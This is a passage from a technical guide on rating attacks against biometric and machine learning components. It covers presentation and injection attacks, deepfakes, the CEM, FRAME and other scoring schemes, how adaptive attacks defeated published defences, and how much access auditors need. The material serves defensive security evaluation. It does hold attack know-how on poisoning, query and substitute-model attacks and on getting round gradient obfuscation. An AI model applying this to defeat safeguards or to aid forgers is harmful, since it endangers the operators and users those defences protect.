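- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector takes for a live person.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes that the whole system accepts as the victim.

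For a given attack potential, ISO/IEC (2024) use the rate of the most successful species:

IAPAR at attack potential A = max IAPARₛ, taken over all tested species s that need no more than A.

Suppose a phone accepts 1% of printed photographs, 3% of pictures on a screen and 12% of paper masks, all within the reach of a Basic attacker. The rate for Basic attackers is 12%, not the average of about 5%.

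The rating therefore determines which fakes an evaluation considers, and the error rate determines whether they succeed often enough to matter. ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes overall security and vulnerability assessment (ISO/IEC, 2023), so the decision to pass or fail a product has to come from elsewhere. Under BIO-iTC's rules, a product fails if an attacker with Basic attack potential can reliably reproduce a fake whose IAPAR exceeds the maximum the developer set in the security target. Two phones can meet the same AVA_VAN level with very different maximums, so a buyer needs to see both the level and the maximum.

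#### How much a small test can show

Evaluators make a limited number of artefacts (fake traits), and small tests can miss a good one. In an early version of its test protocol, BIO-iTC required three artefacts from each of three people and ten presentations of each artefact. The product passed against an artefact that matched at most once. If an artefact matched exactly twice, the evaluator presented it ten more times. The product failed if any artefact matched three times in total.

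Take an artefact that works 10% of the time. If the presentations are independent, the chance that the product passes the test with it is

0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 × 0.349 ≈ 0.80,

where the first three numbers are the chances of no match, one match and two matches in ten tries. An attacker with five tries would get in 41% of the time with the same artefact. If all nine artefacts were this good, the product would have only about a 14% chance of passing. If only one of them were, the evaluator would probably pass the product.

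The penetration tests that follow reduce this risk. The evaluator picks the most promising artefacts, may improve them and can present them as often as the week allows. But an artefact that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never matching in its first ten tries, and the evaluator might then spend the week on others.

#### The decision threshold

Error rates also depend on how strict the developer makes the system. Most systems compute a score and accept anyone above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more fakes but also more genuine users. Tekampe and colleagues suggest setting it with a combined error rate,

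FAR_ω = ω × SFAR + (1 − ω) × FAR,

where SFAR is the share of fakes accepted, FAR is the share of impostors accepted who simply present their own trait, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The developer chooses ω according to how likely fakes are, then balances FAR_ω against the share of genuine users refused. Fakes are less likely at a staffed airport gate than on an unattended phone, so the gate can use a smaller ω.

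Four face recognition systems were tested this way on a database of replayed and printed faces. The test gave equal weight to wrong acceptances and wrong refusals and averaged the error over all values of ω. The average was between 12% and 16% without presentation attack detection and between 2% and 3% with it. The system with the lowest error without detection was no longer the best once all four had it. All the fakes came from one database, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on a new kind of fake. A supplier who quotes these error rates should report them all at the same threshold, because a system can reject every fake by refusing everyone.

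### FIDO's simpler levels

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logins without passwords, certifies biometric products using levels of attack potential instead of adding up points for each attack. An appendix to its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) sorts types of fake into these levels, and laboratories test a set number of types from each. According to Idiap, a Swiss research institute that carries out these tests, a product must keep its rates of false acceptances, false refusals and accepted fakes below set limits.

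According to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), version 2.1 introduced a maximum IAPAR of 15% for certification Level 1 and 7% for Level 2. Version 2.2 cut the number of test subjects from 25 to 15 but raised the number of species at attack Level B from six to eight. Version 3.0 replaced Level 1 with a new framework.

Even a 7% limit is fairly lenient if the attacker can try again. With five independent tries, an attacker would succeed at least once 30% of the time if the success rate per try is 7%, and 56% of the time if it is 15%.

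Fixed levels prevent some disputes between laboratories, which can't disagree over whether a paper mask takes a proficient attacker if FIDO has already assigned the mask a level. But they also give a buyer less information. A level doesn't show whether a fake is hard to make because of the equipment or because the attacker needs the victim's help, and that difference matters to a buyer whose employees might help an attacker.

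### Protection profiles and certificates

A protection profile is a reusable set of Common Criteria requirements for one type of product. Biometric profiles are older than the BEAT method. A Common Criteria presentation lists American profiles from 2003 and 2006, a German one from 2005, and a 2001 security target for the product Bioscrypt Enterprise for NT Logon.

BIO-iTC's profile module covers biometric unlocking and extends a general profile for mobile devices. Evaluators have to follow its supporting document, *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022). The module requires only AVA_VAN.1 and makes presentation attack detection optional, so a certificate based on it doesn't prove that anybody tested the phone with fakes. A buyer can check the security target for two requirements: FIA_MBV_EXT.3, which covers fakes during unlocking,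 and FIA_MBE_EXT.3, which covers them during enrolment.

To keep results comparable, BIO-iTC maintains a toolbox of attacks for the face, eye, fingerprint and veins. Each entry describes how to make and present a fake and includes a suggested rating for the attack. Evaluators can change the rating if they justify it, but they can't skip an entry. BIO-iTC also requires the security target to name the exact version of the toolbox, so a buyer can look up which fakes the laboratory used.

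This consistency makes it harder to keep up with attackers. Evaluators have to search for species published since the toolbox came out, but they can't count one against a product until BIO-iTC adds it to a new version of the toolbox. In the meantime, a phone could pass even though a working attack was already public.

BIO-iTC's *BIO v2.1 PD1 Proposed Draft Overview*, released in January 2026, proposes annexes for testing at AVA_VAN.2 and AVA_VAN.3, as well as additional values for the attack-potential table. These values follow current ISO proposals and may change with them.

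### Injected video and deepfakes

An attacker can also bypass the sensor with an injection attack, in which he feeds a picture or video directly into the software, for instance through a program that simulates a camera. A deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person, can be used in a presentation attack, by playing it on a tablet in front of the camera, or in an injection attack. A detector that looks for screen glare won't catch the injected video, because the camera never filmed a screen.

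FIDO added deepfake video to attack Levels A and B in 2023. The European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) gives guidance on defences and test plans but does not cover presentation attack testing. ISO/IEC are developing an international version. Its first working draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), has a mandatory annex that bases the pass decision on an attack rating. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that the standard, still unfinished, would probably weight attacks by complexity.

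CEN's draft *European requirements for biometric products* (2024) copies its rating method from the injection project and shows how injection changes the factors. If an operator watches the user remotely, the method adds 2 points for identification and 3 for exploitation. If a guard stands beside the user and checks thoroughly, the laboratory can rate the whole attack "not practical". The draft also includes plans for a replicability factor, possibly worth 0, −3 or −6 points. The negative values would lower the rating of an attack that is easy to repeat, which makes sense for a deepfake program that works on any face.

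The CEN draft uses the same 10-point bands as BIO-iTC but links them to different AVA_VAN levels. The mask's 23 points would support AVA_VAN.3 on BIO-iTC's table but only AVA_VAN.2 on CEN's.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, objected to several parts of the draft. It questioned why knowledge of the product scores points for exploitation if the attacker gets everything he needs from the instructions. It also pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to own expensive equipment, because he can order a sophisticated face mask from a public service. These comments date from March 2024, and the final text may differ.

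### What other components can borrow

Developers of other machine learning components could adopt the toolbox fairly easily. A list of known attacks on document screeners, each with instructions and a suggested rating, would give two laboratories the same starting point. It would need a version number and frequent updates, because somebody can, within hours, publish a new way to alter a picture.

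Evaluators should also report success rates by type of attack. If a screener accepts 2% of blurred forgeries and 30% of forgeries with a printed pattern, and both take the same effort, evaluators should report the 30% rate alongside the rating.

The test procedure is harder to transfer. A fake finger meets the scanner at a slightly different angle each time, so ten presentations give some indication of how often it works. But the same picture file, uploaded ten times to the same version of the screener, will normally get the same answer each time. An evaluator therefore has to measure the success rate over many different forgeries, and the result depends on how he chose them. A forger may do better than that rate, because he can use each refusal to improve his next picture.

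Some of the points also depend on physical objects. An attacker needs a new mask for each victim, which takes time and materials, so exploitation can score 18 points. But a forger who has found an alteration that works on any licence can apply it to a thousand files with almost no extra effort. Identification also assumes that the attacker can practise on a copy of the product. An attacker can buy a phone for this, but the operator's screener isn't for sale, so a forger has to practise on the live form or build a substitute model.

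Biometric evaluators also benefit from a task that stays the same. A face recognition system decides whether a face belongs to the enrolled person, and a mask that fools one phone is worth trying on the next. Access to the victim's trait makes sense as a factor only because the attacker is copying a victim. A forger who invents a name and a face for his licence doesn't need anyone's trait, so that factor would always score 0 for him.

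## Rating attacks on other machine learning components

Outside biometrics, evaluators of machine learning components have no agreed rating table. The working group behind the Common Criteria has a working draft of one for image recognition. For now, engineers can borrow from a French scheme for driverless transport, a standard for road vehicles, a scorecard that averages five criteria and a research method that multiplies its factors. The choice of method can change a rating as much as the facts about the attack can.

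### Driverless transport and the missing specification

The French research project PRISSMA ran from April 2021 to April 2024 and designed a security evaluation for driverless vehicles and the roadside units and control centres that support them. *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, by Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, explains that evaluators face a problem before they can rate anything, because they check a product against its specification and a trained model often doesn't have one.

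A developer who wants a model to recognise people trains it on labelled pictures, which define the task indirectly. The developer doesn't write down that a person is 0.8 to 2.2 metres tall, has up to four limbs and may be standing, lying or jumping. Anyone can see the mistake if the model takes a cat for a person, but if it overlooks someone who is blurred, badly lit or half hidden, it is much harder to decide whether the model has a vulnerability.

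The document screener has the same problem. Suppose an applicant photographs his genuine licence, then brightens the picture and crops out his thumb. Few operators would call the altered picture a forgery. Unless the operator has defined "forgery", an evaluator can't tell which accepted pictures count as successful attacks, and so doesn't know what to rate.

Bannour and colleagues use the vehicle's operating domain in place of the missing specification. The developer provides a set of scenarios describing the situations in which the vehicle will drive, and the evaluator judges the model's behaviour against them. The developer must also provide evidence that the training data has correct labels, covers all relevant groups and is up to date. Bannour and colleagues acknowledge that judging this evidence depends mostly on the evaluator's interpretation. They want the evaluator to catch recognisable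 mistakes rather than check an exhaustive proof.

An operating domain for the screener could list the types of licence it handles, the minimum resolution and the edits that an honest applicant may make. Accepting a licence with a swapped photograph would then be a failure, but refusing a picture taken in the dark would not. However, the scenarios cover only what the developer expects, and an attacker looks for other inputs. A forger could upload a picture so blurred that it falls outside the domain. The specification therefore also has to cover such pictures, for instance by requiring the screener to refuse them all.

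#### A fixed budget instead of points

PRISSMA limits the evaluator's resources instead of giving points for the attacker's effort. Bannour and colleagues considered a full Common Criteria evaluation too expensive for driverless transport, because it can take months or years. It also covers only one version of a product, so it makes little sense if the developer replaces that version before the evaluation ends. The screener gets a new model every month, so it would have this problem.

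The project started instead from CSPN, a French certification scheme in which accredited experts test a product for 25 days. It added several tasks from the Common Criteria, such as reviewing the product's architecture and user guides. For a machine learning component, the evaluator surveys published evasion attacks on comparable models and, within CSPN's resource limits, tries to exploit any weakness. Because evasion attacks can take substantial resources to develop, the developer helps by arguing which techniques could work on the model.

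A fixed budget makes the cost of testing predictable, but it gives a buyer less information than a rating does. If the experts find nothing in 25 days, the buyer still knows little about what an attacker could do in six months. CSPN offers evidence of resistance only to Enhanced-Basic attackers. Bannour and colleagues keep CSPN's limits for the attacks but want their scheme to count as high assurance. The extra reviews may help the experts choose better attacks, but they can't replace the effort that a demanding attack needs.

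The developer's arguments are another weak point, because the developer benefits if the evaluator skips a technique that would have worked. An evaluator should ask for test results before ruling out an attack. The project's report is a design for a scheme and has no chapter on trial evaluations, so it provides no evidence of how often 25 days would be enough.

### Attack feasibility for road vehicles

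PRISSMA also applies ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), to the sites where developers build AI components. Carmakers and their suppliers use this standard to manage security risks from a vehicle's design to its decommissioning. Engineers rate how feasible each attack path is, and attack potential is one of the methods they may use.

The standard's example table has the same five factors as the CEM and nearly the same points, but it turns the total into a feasibility level. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A "high" rating therefore means an easy attack, the opposite of its meaning in the CEM.

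The two tables differ most in how they score time. The CEM adds points month by month, while the vehicle table gives 4 points for up to a month and 17 for one to six months. This makes a large difference to the rating of the query attack on the screener, in which a proficient forger needs 1,000 uploads.

| Accounts | Days needed | CEM total | Vehicle table total | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
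| 7 | 29 | 7 | 7 | High |
| 6 | 34 | 10 | 20 | Low |

With one fewer account, the forger needs only five more days, but the attack's rating drops from high feasibility to low. An engineer who rates a query attack with this table should check how close its duration is to a month, and whether the attacker could shorten it by opening another account.

The vehicle table also gives the same rating to some attacks that the CEM table would distinguish. An expert might need a month to design stickers that make a car misread a stop sign, and this attack scores 10 points. Once the expert has published the design, a layman can print the stickers, and that attack scores 0 points. The vehicle table rates both as high feasibility, although many more people could carry out the second.

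Bannour and colleagues point out that the standard covers the development of vehicles and their components but sets no requirements for the environment in which they operate. That environment includes stickers on a stop sign, so the developer of a sign-recognition model can still rate the attack but can't assume that someone else will keep signs free of stickers.

### Averaging five criteria

*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) describes a simpler method, which scores each attack from 1 to 3 on five criteria, where 3 is the easiest for the attacker. Two French organisations, Campus Cyber for cybersecurity and Hub France IA for AI, wrote the paper to help specialists in both fields discuss attacks.

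| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Several weeks to several months | Several days to a week | A few hours to a day |
| Resources | Those of a state or intelligence agency | Those of an organised group | Those of an amateur |
| Expertise | Advanced skills or purpose-built tools | Simple techniques or public tools | No particular skills or tools |
| Knowledge of the system | Complete | Partial | None |
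| Access | Administrator or similar rights | An internal user's account | Open to the public |

The average gives the "technical ease" of the attack:

technical ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5.

The technical ease score, rounded to a whole number, is low (1), medium (2) or high (3). For example, an attacker might manipulate a public chatbot by feeding it data that its developer later uses for retraining. This attack scores 3 on every criterion, so its technical ease is high.

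Averaging can hide the one requirement that makes an attack hard. An attack that takes five months but is otherwise easy scores (1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/5 = 2.6, which rounds to 3, or high ease. The CEM gives the same attack 15 points for time alone, so the attack requires Moderate potential. An attack that needs administrator rights but nothing else also scores 2.6, even though very few people have those rights. For an attack to have low technical ease, at least three of the five criteria must have the lowest score.

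The method gives very different attacks on the document screener the same rating. The scores below are illustrative, and the last column repeats the CEM ratings from the earlier example.

| Attack path | Time | Resources | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Average | Technical ease | CEM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from one account | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | Medium | 22 |
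| Queries from ten accounts | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | Medium | 7 |
| Substitute model, standard hardware | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | Medium | 10 |
| Poisoning | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | Medium | 13 |
| Reuse of a published attack | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | High | 0 |

Both query attacks get the lowest score for time because 20 days and 200 days each count as weeks or months. An operator could greatly delay the forger by limiting each applicant to one account, but this would not change the attack's technical difficulty.

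Campus Cyber and Hub France IA also average an attack's impact on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability. In their example, an attack that severely damages availability and reliability but hardly affects the other two has a medium impact. An operator whose service is down for a week might rate the impact higher.

The two organisations call their analysis of technical ease purely subjective and ask readers to adapt the scales to their own situation. They consider the time criterion particularly unreliable, because an attack that took a day to prepare three years ago may be quicker now. The method is useful for a first discussion of which attacks deserve attention, especially if the participants keep all five scores next to the average, but it is too coarse to support a security claim.

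### Multiplying the factors

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks the attacks on a particular system by risk. The system's owner chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about the system, what this attacker can do, and how much harm various failures would cause. Software then calculates a risk score from 0 to 10 for each attack in a prepared list.

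Each condition that an attack depends on gets a score between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully met). Examples are the ability to change training data and the amount of feedback the model gives. The feasibility of attack a is the product

F(a) = Score(f₁) × Score(f₂) × … × Score(fₘ),

where f₁ to fₘ are the conditions relevant to that attack. Multiplication avoids the main fault of averaging, because a single impossible step reduces the product to 0. But it makes the result depend on how finely somebody has divided the attack into conditions. Two conditions that each score 0.8 give 0.64, and five of them give about 0.33.

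FRAME also has rules for certain combinations. For example, if a model returns only its final decision, every attack that needs confidence scores gets a risk score of 0. This rule would apply to the document screener.

#### Why the scores are relative

The software takes the logarithm of each product. This turns multiplication into addition, so each condition in effect contributes points, as in the CEM table. The software then rescales the results so the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.

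Suppose three attacks on the screener have products of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. After rescaling, their feasibility scores are 1, 0.67 and 0, so the least feasible attack gets 0 even though it is possible. If the operator introduces a control that halves all three products, the rescaled scores do not change.

The scores can therefore help an owner decide which attack to deal with first, but they don't show whether the system is well protected. They are also unsuitable for comparing products, because each product's easiest attack gets the same feasibility score no matter how hard that attack is. The CEM table doesn't have this problem, because an attack's points don't depend on which other attacks the evaluator has listed.

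#### Success rates from published papers

FRAME includes a success rate, which the CEM table lacks. Shapira and colleagues collected results from academic papers published since 2010 and used a language model to extract the details of each attack. They checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8.

If the collection contains attacks that match the system and attacker exactly, the software uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step and calculates a weighted average,

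SR = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where Bᵢ is the average success rate at step i and the weight wᵢ is larger for closer matches. For example, if close matches succeed 80% of the time and have a weight of 3, and looser ones succeed 40% of the time and have a weight of 1, the estimate is 70%.

Estimating the rate from the literature costs much less than testing the product, but the estimate may be far from the product's true rate. Shukla and colleagues' attack, for example, worked far better on one ImageNet classifier than on another under the same limits. An owner whose model resembled both classifiers would get an average that matches neither rate. Researchers may also be more likely to publish attacks that work. The estimate is reasonable for choosing which attacks to test first, but it can't replace testing.

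#### The final score

FRAME multiplies the rescaled feasibility by the success rate to get a likelihood. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks and combines the two as

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).

FRAME calculates the risk score as 10 × L × I, with a maximum of 10, where L is the likelihood and I the impact. Shapira and colleagues say that I should rise with the severity of the damage, but their printed formula for I multiplies terms of the form 1 − Score(i), so I falls as severity rises. For a single impact with a severity of 0.9, the formula gives 0.1. They probably meant 1 minus that product, which gives 0.9. With a likelihood of 0.7, the risk score would be 0.7 under the printed formula and 6.3 under the probable correction. Anyone using FRAME should check which formula the software uses.

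#### Testing on six applications

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware classifier, a satellite communication system and a model that scores product reviews for an online shop. For the review model, the attacker posed as a buyer. The highest risk score, 5.98, went to an attack in which the attacker submits many versions of a review and watches where each one appears on the page. An attack prepared on a substitute model came second with 5.59, and the next three scored below 3.

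Developers and researchers who worked on each system agreed that the top five attacks were the most serious. Three experts in adversarial machine learning rated the method's overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. However, they had seen FRAME's ranking before they judged it, which makes agreement more likely. Shapira and colleagues do not report having experts rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's ranking, or carrying out a few attacks from the top and bottom of the list, either of which would be a stronger test.

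The experts suggested adding a question about the number of queries, because monitoring may detect an attack that needs very many. Without that question, an attack on the screener that takes 50 uploads could get the same feasibility rating as one that takes 100,000.

Shapira and colleagues also used the review model to show how the ranking changes after adversarial retraining, a defence in which the developer trains a model on examples of attacks. They multiplied the old risk score by the attack's success rate after retraining, so at a rate of 30% the highest score fell from 5.98 to 1.80. This exaggerates the benefit unless the attack had always succeeded before retraining, because the old score already included a success rate. If the attack's success rate had fallen from 60% to 30%, its risk should have halved to 2.99.

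### What standards bodies are working on

The CEM table and the ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility rating are part of published standards, but neither was made specifically for machine learning. PRISSMA's scheme, the technical-ease indicator and FRAME are proposals from research projects or working groups.

ISO/IEC 25959 is the closest thing to a future agreed method and will contain an attack-potential table for deep-learning image recognition. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 mentions face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance as uses and allows others to apply the table elsewhere. The document screener classifies pictures, so it would probably fall within the standard's scope. ISO lists the text as a second working draft whose comment period has closed.

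*Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (ICCC, 2026), the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, reports that eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States are still developing attack scenarios for the standard. They may later start a project to test the ratings on a model product. Until someone runs such a test, evaluators won't know whether two laboratories would give the same attack similar scores.

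A second project, ISO/IEC 26160, covers the rest of the evaluation. According to ISO, it will explain how to apply the Common Criteria's assurance requirements and the CEM's evaluation steps to AI, and consider a new class of security functions for AI. The working group is also studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation needs to change, because it was designed for products installed on customers' premises and may not suit AI or cloud services.

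National agencies and companies have also made proposals. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI set up a working group with evaluation laboratories in 2025. The group has extended the Common Criteria with general methods that aren't tied to one use or evaluation level, and it wants to seek international approval, according to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026). ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a modular protection profile for machine learning systems in general.

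Preliminary results in ENISA's 2024 slides, *AI and Cybersecurity*, suggest that the EU's existing certification schemes for IT products and cloud services need further functional and assurance requirements to cover AI. ENISA based the attack-potential levels in this work on its general method for assessing the cybersecurity of a whole sector. CEN/CLC's *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard with a clause on attacker knowledge, is planned for publication in January 2027.

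#### A robustness requirement for SESIP

GlobalPlatform maintains SESIP, a lighter evaluation method for connected devices. Wallace Ruiz of the testing company DEKRA proposes using it for AI components in his slides, *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*. GlobalPlatform has not adopted the proposal.

His sample requirement sets a maximum change to an input and a maximum error rate for the model under such changes. For example, a supplier could promise that the screener will accept no more than 2% of forged licences when an attacker changes each colour value by up to 8 brightness steps. An evaluator can test this promise, but the promise doesn't cover larger changes.

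Wallace Ruiz makes the tests harder at each SESIP level:

- Level 2: random changes or publicly available tools.
- Level 3: state-of-the-art attacks designed for the product's field.
- Levels 4 and 5: formal or semi-formal arguments that the model is robust.

The levels describe what the evaluator does, not how much effort the attack takes. They may also overlap, because a researcher can publish a state-of-the-art attack as a free tool. An evaluator at level 2 would then have to decide whether to use it. Wallace Ruiz notes that a catalogue of attack methods for AI is still missing. Such a catalogue could settle these cases in advance, as BIO-iTC's toolbox does for biometrics.

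For now, an evaluator of the document screener can cite the CEM table as an agreed method, but he must justify his own choices about how to convert queries into time or classify a rented computer.

### How the methods treat queries, computing power, data and success

The table compares how each method handles four factors that strongly affect attacks on machine learning. "Data access" means the attacker's ability to read or change the training data.

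| Method | Queries | Computing power | Data access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM table | Through elapsed time, if the product limits attempts | Equipment | No separate factor; secret data can count as knowledge of the product | No factor |
| PRISSMA (Bannour and colleagues) | As many as the evaluator can make within the test budget | One of the limits on the evaluator's resources | Audits of the developer's site check how well it protects the data | No required rate |
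| ISO/SAE 21434, attack-potential option | Through elapsed time, with a large jump after one month | Equipment | No separate factor, as in the CEM | No factor |
| Technical ease (Campus Cyber and Hub France IA) | Only through time spent | Resources | No separate criterion; access covers account rights | No criterion |
| FRAME (Shapira and colleagues) | Type of feedback counts, but not the number of queries | Part of the attacker's resources | Ability to change training data is a condition; attacks using similar data have separate entries | Estimate from published papers |
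| SESIP proposal (Wallace Ruiz) | Not in the sample requirement | Not in the sample requirement | Not in the sample requirement | Maximum error rate within a stated limit on changes |

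## Checking whether a rating holds

A rating depends on the easiest attack the evaluator found. On the CEM table, an attack that failed in testing doesn't count, so carrying out an easy attack badly can raise a product's rating as much as a good defence would. Suppose the document screener's operator has limited each person to one account. The easiest attack is then the substitute model, at 10 points, and the screener can meet AVA_VAN.2. If the evaluator carries out that attack badly and it fails, the next easiest is the query attack, at 22 points, and the same screener appears to meet AVA_VAN.4.

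Four checks catch different failures:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Did the evaluator adapt the attack to the defence? | A weak attack fails, and its path drops out of the rating |
| Did the evaluator have enough access? | The evaluator overlooks an attack that a better-informed tester would find |
| Would another evaluator give the same score? | The total reflects one person's judgement |
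| How long does the score last? | The attack has become easier since the test |

### Did the evaluator adapt the attack to the defence?

Published defences have often looked strong only because their designers tested them with weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each defence's designers claimed it resisted white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without making the model much harder to fool. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

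The seven defences obstructed the gradient in different ways. Some added a step that has no gradient, such as converting each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. The researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences changed the picture at random before classifying it, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random changes. Others passed the picture through so many steps that the gradient vanished or exploded, and the researchers rewrote the problem to avoid the long computation.

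One defence resized each picture at random and added a random border. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as computationally impossible. Averaging over the random changes made that attack practical, and accuracy fell to 0%, so the 32.8% figure reflected the weakness of the original attack.

Both defences that held up used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy when each colour value could change by up to 0.031, and the other kept 15% when the limit was about half that.

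Designers then began to test more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

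Another defence used a separate detector for each class of picture, and an attacker had to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier chose. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, which wasted much of the permitted change to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to withstand attack, but when they targeted one class at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

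The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't show how often defences fail in general. Some also kept part of their claimed accuracy. But all thirteen had passed peer review at leading conferences, so an evaluator shouldn't accept a designer's own tests as sufficient. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass defences for large language models.

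Defences still lag behind attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in tests, but hard to scale to large models and of little help against kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Certified defences offer mathematical guarantees, but usually only for changes too small for a person to notice.

#### Signs of a weak test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five results that suggest a faulty attack:

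- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on changes doesn't always succeed.
- Random guessing finds successful inputs where a gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The third sign is easy to check on the screener. With no limit on changes, an attacker could turn the fake licence into a copy of a genuine one that the screener accepts. If an evaluator's attack fails even without a limit, the attack isn't working properly.

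A test without any of these signs can still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of obfuscated gradients. They focus on defences that add random noise inside the network.

The evaluator should also count a forgery as accepted if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack gets 30% of forgeries accepted and another gets a different 30% accepted. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 30%, but a forger who tries both succeeds with 60%. The gap can be large in practice. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which worst-case robustness was below random guessing.

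An attack adapted to the screener must also target the undisclosed check for edited pictures. If the evaluator fools only the classifier and the check then rejects every picture, he has shown only that an unadapted attack fails. He should look for pictures that pass both the classifier and the check, and his report should list the attacks he tried, what he changed for this defence and which attempts failed.

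### Did the evaluator have enough access?

An evaluator who can only submit images and read the outputs will miss some attacks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor might have.

| Access | What the auditor gets | For the document screener |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Uploads through the form |
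| Grey-box | Some internal information | The score behind each answer |
| White-box | Parameters and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | A copy of the June model |
| De facto white-box | Any test on the model, but no way to copy its parameters | Tests run on the operator's server |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and internal test results | The preprocessing code and the 100,000 submissions |

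Their white-box access doesn't include the training data, although a white-box attacker knows that data under Vassilev and colleagues' general definition. A report that uses the term "white-box evaluation" should therefore specify what the evaluator received.

An auditor with only black-box access can't try every possible input, so they pick the ones that seem relevant and can easily miss a backdoor that responds only to a small printed mark. The auditor also can't test parts of the system separately, so if the screener refuses a forgery, they can't tell whether the classifier or the check for edited pictures was responsible. And a developer who knows the test cases in advance can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

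White-box access also makes attacks stronger and faster, because the auditor can compute the gradient instead of estimating it from queries. Casper and colleagues therefore consider white-box audits better at finding problems, even in systems that users can only access as black boxes.

Outside-the-box access matters most when evaluating poisoning. An evaluator who can see the submissions and their labels can check whether accepted forgeries enter the next training set as genuine documents. An evaluator who could only upload pictures through the form would learn this slowly, if at all.

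Black-box tests have the advantage of examining the system people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this point and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but leaves open when an auditor needs more. An evaluator of the screener should use both kinds of test, first searching for attacks on a copy of the model and then uploading the successful pictures through the form, because the form might shrink or compress them enough to make the attack fail.

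Suppliers may worry that an evaluator will leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely, develop them on a mock version of the model, or work at the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Inspectors of nuclear facilities already work on site. Remote access is harder to arrange safely, because someone could reconstruct the parameters from the results of well-chosen tests. A locked room and an offline computer would probably be enough to protect a single classifier.

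#### Rating what an outsider would need

An evaluator may use white-box access to find an attack but should rate the attack by what an outsider would need to learn. Suppose an expert evaluator spends one afternoon with the June model computing a faint pattern that gets most fake licences accepted. If he scores his own effort, the total is 6 points, all for expertise. This is too low because the supplier won't give the model to a forger.

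The evaluator could instead assume that a forger must steal the parameters, which brings the total to 25. That is too high if the forger can find an equally good pattern without them. To check, the evaluator could give a colleague only the information an outsider could get and ask him to attack the screener with a substitute model. If the colleague succeeds within a month on an ordinary computer, the rating is 10. If the colleague fails, the evaluator still has to try the query attack before treating theft as the easiest route.

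A defence that fails against a white-box attacker may still hinder a weaker one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests this possibility on nine defences, using adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength. But a rating shouldn't assume that a black-box attacker knows too little. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that any convincing attacker model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

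### Would another evaluator give the same score?

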